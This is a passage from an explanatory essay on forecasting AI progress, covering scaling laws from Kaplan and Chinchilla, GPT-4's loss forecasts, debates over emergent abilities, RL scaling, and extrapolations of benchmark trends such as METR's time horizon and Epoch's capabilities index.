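Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters. Taking logarithms gives log *L* = constant − 0.076 log *N*, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The team found similar lines for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

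Suppose a developer wants to predict the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters before paying to train it. She first trains models with 1 million and 10 million parameters and gets the losses the formula gives, 4.02 and 3.37. The tenfold increase in size multiplied the loss by 0.84. Going from 10 million to 1 billion takes two more tenfold increases, so she predicts a loss of 3.37 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 2.38. Perplexity would fall from 56 for the smallest model to 11 for the largest. In practice, developers fit the line to many small models, because an error in the slope throws the prediction off more the further they extend the line.

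The prediction assumes that the large model is the same kind of model as the small ones, trained on the same mix of text with the same procedure. Some design details mattered little; for example, Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. They saw no sign of the lines bending at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

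### The forecasts for Chinchilla and GPT-4

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and text should instead grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each.

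They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it during training, and it should reach its lowest value at about the time training stops. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. Those readings were too high, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

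One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods was to fit this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same compute, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

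The team then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This was a demanding test of the extrapolation, because Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest used in the fixed-budget experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Most of the largest models at the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the new formula, even an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend lines, assuming that developers would keep adding parameters without adding training text, would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve. Chinchilla's MMLU score was higher than the 63.4% that a panel of 73 forecasters had expected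 the best model to reach by June 2023, more than a year later.

The revised law also has weaknesses. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models at the largest scale, and they found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a straight line implied, so they may still have overestimated it. The fitted constants are less certain than they look. Fitting the parametric formula gave an exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, but the other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data to re-examine these estimates.

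OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a larger extrapolation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on an internal codebase excluded from the training data. It fitted *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is compute, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

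OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions. The company fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate), using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

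These are advance forecasts over a huge range of compute, and the HumanEval result concerns something people want models to do. It is strong evidence that forecasters can foresee some specific abilities. But OpenAI published the forecasts and the outcomes together, so outsiders have to trust the company about when it made them and whether it made others that failed. The method also worked only for problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts.

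In the same report, OpenAI gave an example of a trend that reversed. It came from Hindsight Neglect, an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt describes several bets and says whether each was worth taking. In every example, the good bets won money and the bad ones lost it. The model must then judge a bet whose result does not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. It should answer from the expected value, but the examples fit the wrong rule, judging by the result, equally well. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

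### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

Because the loss is an average over the whole test text, any single ability has little effect on it. Suppose the digits in sums make up one token in 100,000. If the probability a model gives to the correct digits rises from 1% to nearly 100%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its overall loss falls by less than 0.0001, which is too little to notice on a graph.

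*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which an ability appeared abruptly while the loss fell smoothly. It compares the loss to a seasonal average of the weather, which is easier to predict than the weather on any one day. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and the full model scored 60%.

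They also pointed out that people can give these models any input they like, so a developer may not know that a model has an ability until somebody happens to try it. Better curve-fitting can't solve this problem, because a forecaster can extrapolate performance only on tests that already exist.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called the abrupt cases "emergent", defining an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples included arithmetic, truthful question-answering and using step-by-step reasoning to solve word problems.

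Experts can misjudge why a model's performance stays flat as it grows. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it did better than chance.

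The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is designed and trained. Wei and colleagues reported that training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got this benefit in smaller models with a different architecture. The size at which one family of models gains an ability is therefore a poor guide to the size at which another family will.

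### How the choice of metric creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An addition test usually gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they counted correct digits instead, accuracy rose steadily with model size and the sudden jump disappeared, according to Quanta Magazine.

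Suppose, for example, that a model must get 20 independent steps right to answer a question, and that it gets each one right with probability *p*. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*²⁰. Suppose also that the loss per step, −ln *p*, halves whenever compute grows tenfold.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
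|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly both score zero. A researcher who saw only those scores would have nothing to extrapolate and would be surprised by the larger models' scores. With the loss per step for the same two models, the researcher could draw a line through the two values and predict 61% for the largest model.

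She could also run the second model many thousands of times, since it would get a whole answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. OpenAI relied on the same idea when it sampled answers to HumanEval problems until every small model had solved them. Its use of −log(pass rate) also makes sense, because in the invented example this quantity is 20 times the loss per step, so it follows a power law even though the pass rate does not.

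Schaeffer and his co-authors thus weakened the inference that an ability absent in small models is unpredictable. Anyone who needs the whole answer will still see a jump, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The smooth measure was available beforehand, because a researcher who knows the correct answer can always check how much probability a model gives it. Yudkowsky had complained about smooth measures found afterwards, which he said someone can always do. This check is harder for tasks like running a business or doing original research, where nobody can list the steps in advance and many answers would do.

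Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation in their own paper and found it incomplete. Many of their examples were classification tasks, in which the model picks one option rather than working through a long chain of steps. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's team acknowledged that some real jumps might exist.

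Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified a reason why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. A model's score depends on the probability it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10%, no wrong option more than 8%, and the rest to words that aren't options. It gets the question right. A larger model has learned to answer with one of the options, and gives the right one 30% and a wrong one 35%. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

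### How often the scores follow the loss

A downstream scaling law predicts a model's scores on particular tasks. Many of these laws first predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, revisited an earlier study of 46 tasks to check how often the link between loss and score was regular. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

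Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly minor choices could change the result. Researchers usually measure the loss on separate validation text. On a test of conversational question-answering, one training corpus looked better than another when that text came from web pages, but worse when it came from computer code. When they compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed different trends in the two groups' results. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. One known difference between the two setups was the number of answer choices.

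The 39% figure depends on which tasks the earlier researchers chose and how large their models were, so it shouldn't be read as the share of AI abilities that people can predict. A task that is too hard for every model in a study will show no trend. In one of the ten comparisons, a trend was missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. But the 18 regular cases are fits to known results, not advance forecasts.

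The link between loss and score may also no longer hold when developers change the mix of training text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as that mix stays the same. Developers change it all the time, often to improve a particular skill.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every task follows the same type of curve. They trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models and used it to extend the accuracy curves of other models. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. This is the most encouraging result for people outside the large companies,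 since the network needs no secret data. But this was a back-test on existing models, and whether two points is a small error depends on how much the scores changed.

Another approach, called observational scaling, is to collect the scores of many developers' finished models and relate them to the compute each model used. Because developers train their models differently, the results are more realistic but less exact. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar training compute can perform very differently because of what developers do after the main training run. It also cites a finding that training on material close to the test can make scores look more predictable. A close relationship between compute and scores may therefore partly reflect developers preparing their models for the same test.

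### Reinforcement learning

Much of the training after the main run is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward when it succeeds. Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for RL, by more than ten times between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The older scaling laws don't cover this stage.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that would. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip.) They had models solve mathematics problems and fitted the share they got right, *R*, to an S-shaped curve:

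*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *M* is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, it reaches 40% when *C* equals *M*. With *B* equal to 1, it reaches 52% at four times that compute.

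In their largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. The curve also held for a larger model and for training on mathematics and programming together. In three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02.

Changes to the recipe moved the ceiling by much more than that. In one experiment, doing part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at low compute were worse at high compute, and some were too unstable to run for long. The good predictions came from stable recipes, which the researchers had found by trying many others.

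Khatri and colleagues also extrapolated only a short way, predicting performance at twice the compute they had fitted, whereas OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models with one ten-thousandth of its compute. If a developer's RL budget grows tenfold from one model to the next, a method that has worked for a doubling has been tested over less than a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

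The researcher's choice of curve matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of RL training, one that flattens out and one that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Over those steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. As training continued to nearly twice the compute, the curve without a ceiling increasingly overestimated the scores. The predictions held up well for mathematics, which the models had trained on, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

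Khatri's team likewise made their main predictions about held-out problems from the collection they trained on, and left open how well the results would carry over to other tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. In RL, a system's behaviour determines what data it learns from, so the data change as it improves. The researchers fitted scaling laws accurately in a game called Craftax, but the best achievable results did not follow a single line throughout training. They concluded that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments.

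### What an outsider would have to know

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, and sometimes its scores, from its training recipe and amount of compute. The developer knows both and has the results of the smaller training runs needed to fit the law. Outsiders usually have none of this information. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, training method and compute, so nobody else could have repeated its forecast even after the model came out.

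Outsiders can estimate the compute, but how much an error matters depends on what they are forecasting. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a tenfold error in compute changes the predicted loss by about 11%. In the 20-step example above, the same error can turn a forecast of 14% into 2% or 37%. Budgets also depend on business decisions, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws affect those decisions because predictable improvement makes a large investment less risky.

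Improvements from new training recipes are even harder to predict. Chinchilla's gain came from dividing the same compute better between model size and training data, and the gain in Khatri's experiments came from a change in numerical precision. A developer who makes such a discovery can rerun the small experiments and fit a new scaling curve within weeks, but a forecaster outside the company may not learn about it until the finished model appears. Scaling laws also don't predict how often such discoveries will happen.

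Christiano can cite these results as evidence that much of ML progress is smooth and can be predicted in advance, including, in the case of HumanEval, progress in something useful. The results help less in choosing whom to believe, because the methods are public. A developer that has correctly predicted its own model's loss deserves trust in its predictions about a larger model of the same kind, but its forecast of AGI would depend on recipes that don't exist yet and abilities that nobody has a test for. People without access to the small runs usually extrapolate public benchmark scores over calendar time instead, which combines the effects of growing budgets and new recipes in a single trend line.

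## Extending benchmark trends into the future

Forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores by plotting them against the models' release dates and extending the line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the growth in training compute for leading models at roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. As long as compute keeps growing and training methods keep improving at about their past rates, the release date can serve as a proxy for both.

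### What goes into the line

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. They convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), extend the log-odds in a straight line and convert back. Suppose the best model on some benchmark scored 20% in January 2024 and 40% in January 2025. Its log-odds rose from −1.39 to −0.41, a gain of 0.98. The same gain every year gives 64% in January 2026, 83% in 2027 and 93% in 2028.

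To extend a benchmark trend, a forecaster has to decide what to measure, how far back to start and what shape of curve to fit. The choice of what to measure can change the scores a great deal, even on a single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got a score of about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, which is the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. A forecaster who mixes scores from simple scaffolds with scores from the best ones can mistake better scaffolds for better models.

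An earlier starting date includes more models in the trend, but if progress has sped up, the early years lower the forecast. A later starting date lets the forecast adjust faster, but a couple of unusually good releases can then look like a new trend.

Curves that fit past data about equally well can also give very different forecasts. An S-curve, for example, begins like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling. When it has reached a tenth of that ceiling, it is only a tenth lower than the exponential, a gap too small to notice if the measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. As the review also warns, extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

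### Back-tests of benchmark forecasts

In 2024 David Owen modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of training compute. Pimpale and colleagues report that he could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. An average is easier to forecast partly because an unexpected gain on one task can offset an unexpected failure on another.

Pimpale's team then compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. They took 38 models with results on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted it into a score. This measure was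 either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or a weighted combination of its benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily, in percentage points.

| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the combined score |
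|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best methods started from the release date, which is public, so outsiders can use them. But an error of eight points is small only if scores moved by much more than that, and some of the test periods lasted just two months. The back-test shows how the six methods compare with one another, but not how much they improve on a forecast of no change, because the team didn't make that comparison.

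Forecasting through a general measure helps because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' results and a few of a new model's scores to predict the rest of its scores. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical error was 12 points with one known score and 3.7 points with ten. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 7.3 points to 2.4. These predictions were across benchmarks, not over time, but they mean that forecasts of forty benchmarks for the same month should be counted as far fewer than forty independent forecasts.

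*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) back-tested its forecasts and compared them with a simple baseline. It estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. The researchers fitted this boundary to openly available models from one period and checked it against those from the next, mostly three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute.

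Knowing the compute helped, but the baseline was already fairly close. The exceptions were a mathematics benchmark, on which new models kept exceeding the old boundary, and to a lesser extent an instruction-following test. The researchers checked only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the good results apply to newer models of familiar size, not to larger ones.

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts of future scores. For January 2026 they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they predicted 55% and 66%. Their central date for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, which covers research engineering in ML, they expected models to match the human expert baseline around December 2026,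 but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that these forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all their data predated models trained to reason at length before answering.

These intervals show that a trend line can fit the data well and still leave the predicted date uncertain by years. Two forecasters, one expecting expert-level research engineering in 2026 and the other in 2032, could both have cited the same calculation.

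### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks that reach their ceiling are no use for long trends. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, avoids the ceiling of 100% by measuring how long the tasks are that a model can do. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, and then has each model attempt them. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, METR estimates the model's chance of success as

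*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it.

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that the faster pace, if real, was a doubling every four months. Both rates were public before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so we can test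 them against that model's horizon.

METR (2026) published the figures for this test in January. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Doubling every seven months gives 60 × 2^(9/7), or about 146 minutes, for November, and doubling every four months gives about 285. METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729.

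The faster, four-month rate did better, but uncertainty in the measurements weakens this evidence. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the result favours the four-month rate by about 9 to 1 when we treat only the figure for Opus 4.5 as uncertain. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and allowing for that as well lowers the odds to about 4 to 1, or two bits of evidence.

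Starting from a single model is also crude because the result depends on which model is chosen. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes. The next table repeats the calculation from o3 and adds Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026.

| Starting model | Model to predict | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
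| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| o3 | Opus 4.5 | 4.2 hours | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12.0 hours |
| o3 | Opus 4.6 | 5.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 12.0 hours |

When the forecasts start from o3, the result for Opus 4.5 is about midway between them. Opus 4.6 is closer to the faster forecast from either starting point, though its horizon falls to 7.2 hours if METR counts only its private tasks. Some growth was foreseeable in all four comparisons. A forecast of no change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been too low for Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than five, while even the seven-month trend line was off by a factor of only a little over two.

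A line fitted to many models depends less on any one of them, but the forecaster must again choose a starting date. METR's January estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The following projections all start from the estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
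|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

The last column ranges from less than two weeks of full-time work to most of a working year. All three rows use METR's measurements and the same kind of curve, so two people can both claim to be following METR's trend while expecting very different progress by late 2027.

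### How firm the measurements are

METR changed its set of tasks between the original forecasts and the January figures, enlarging it from 170 to 228. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR attributes the steeper trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

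Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models with results on both collections. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast made on the old tasks will therefore look too low when scored on the new ones. The comparison above happens to hold on both collections, since the old tasks gave 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 for Opus 4.5, nearly the same growth as the new ones. But the interval for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the seven-month forecast.

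Costa also collected 71 quantitative results about the progress of leading models, 52 of which came from METR's programme. That proportion reflects his choice of records, but dozens of points on one organisation's graph share the same tasks and statistical method, so a mistake in either would affect many of them at once.

METR found such a mistake in early 2026. Its fitting procedure had made every success curve a little too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, which is still closer to the four-month forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than to the seven-month one. In a review of the remaining uncertainties that March, METR (2026) showed that better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and changing all those failures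 to successes reduced the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The formula has a single slope for each model, so failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push the point of 50% success towards longer tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters more, and often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the times for the rest were estimated.

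Equal steps on METR's graph may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's type of curve did, though most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

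The reanalysis gives only limited support to the idea that this flat stretch produced the acceleration of 2024, though leading models were passing through it at about that time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, and the result matched METR's graph almost exactly after rescaling. METR's figures may thus be a good record of how ability grew, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those METR now has.

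By the spring of 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. That was still the latest addition in mid-August. Readers could no longer check the three projections above against a measured horizon with much confidence.

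The lack of longer tasks also leaves a dispute about the curve unsettled. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with a combination of S-curves, one for the underlying models and one for the later gains from training them to reason. If this model is right, progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and points out that when only the early part of such a curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The S-curve model and METR's exponential make similar projections until about July 2026, and begin to diverge just where METR's measurements stop being reliable, so a good fit up to then is no reason to prefer either one.

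### Epoch's capabilities index

A second long trend combines many benchmarks. Any one benchmark is too hard for weak models and too easy for strong ones, so it distinguishes models only within a limited range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which researchers at Epoch AI helped to write, estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark connect the two, which puts years of progress on a single scale. However, a point on this scale has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of work.

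The paper found growth of 0.55 units a year and extended that trend three years, to October 2028. The result was equivalent to a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper called the forecast naive and noted that the trend might already have changed and that AI systems might speed up AI research.

Epoch AI later examined whether the trend had changed, using a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, finds that progress sped up in April 2024. The best score rose by around 15 points a year after that month, about 90% faster than before. A further Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the new pace has held.

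GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. Thirteen months at 15 points a year would bring the best score to about 166 in September 2026, while the slower rate from before April 2024 would bring it to about 159. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 that month. The data Epoch used to find the trend included the first four months of this period but not the other nine. Straight-line extrapolation worked better here than it did for METR, because no ceiling limited the scores and the rate did not change again.

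### When AI will match the best forecasters

Researchers have also extrapolated trends in how well AI systems forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, on which language models and people predict future events. When the institute updated the benchmark in October 2025, it compared its results with two conflicting predictions. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two.

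The best language model then had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. (On this halved version of the score, a 50% forecast gets 0.25.) The leading models' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the 0.02 gap would close in about 15 months. The institute projected parity in November 2026 from its fitted line, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

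By the middle of 2026, the best AI systems were close to matching professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* made a similar calculation from Metaculus's comparison of the two groups. It estimated a score of about 31 for the best systems in July, after allowing for specialised scaffolds, against 36 for the professionals. The systems were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up in about six months, around the start of 2027. In Metaculus's most recent seasonal tournament, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. About fifty questions are too few to show which of several nearly equal competitors is best, but the result is hard to reconcile with Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years.

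The projected date of parity depends on how parity is defined. One reader of the institute's announcement objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a model could overtake the typical superforecaster well before it beat the group. ForecastBench and Metaculus also ask different questions and use different scores, so models need not reach parity on both at the same time.

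Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will change society gradually, have predicted that AI forecasting will stop improving at about the human level. They think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events, because the remaining error is due to chance, and that AI will not do meaningfully better. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear within two years whether they are right. A steady trend and one that levels off at the human level look the same until AI systems reach that level, so the success of the extrapolation so far does not count against Kapoor and Narayanan.

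### How large the breaks were

Christiano's 2021 test for a break requires a year with four times more change than any year before it. Epoch's index did not pass, since its growth slightly less than doubled. Whether the time horizon passes depends on the unit. It fails on a logarithmic scale, where its growth rate roughly doubled, from one doubling every 196 days to one every 89. But measured in minutes, a horizon that doubles every 131 days gains about seven times more each year than the year before, so it would pass every year without any change in its growth rate.

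Yudkowsky's objection to smooth measures found afterwards applies to the time horizon up to March 2025, because METR had seen those results when it proposed the measure. It doesn't apply to the growth since then, which METR measured on a scale it had already published. That growth was at least as fast as the original trend, and predicting it from a seven-month doubling time gave a much smaller error than assuming no change. On these two measures, Christiano's expectation of mostly incremental progress has held up well.

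The timing of the acceleration is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Epoch dated it to April 2024 using data that ran until December 2025. In March 2025, METR could say only that its trend might have accelerated. A forecaster in April 2024 would reasonably have extended the older, slower trend, and a year later her forecast would have been about 7 points too low on Epoch's index, or half a year's progress at the new rate. Some extrapolations have missed by more. Researchers who extrapolated data up to April 2026 predicted that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the new model's time horizon is already between 8 minutes and an hour.

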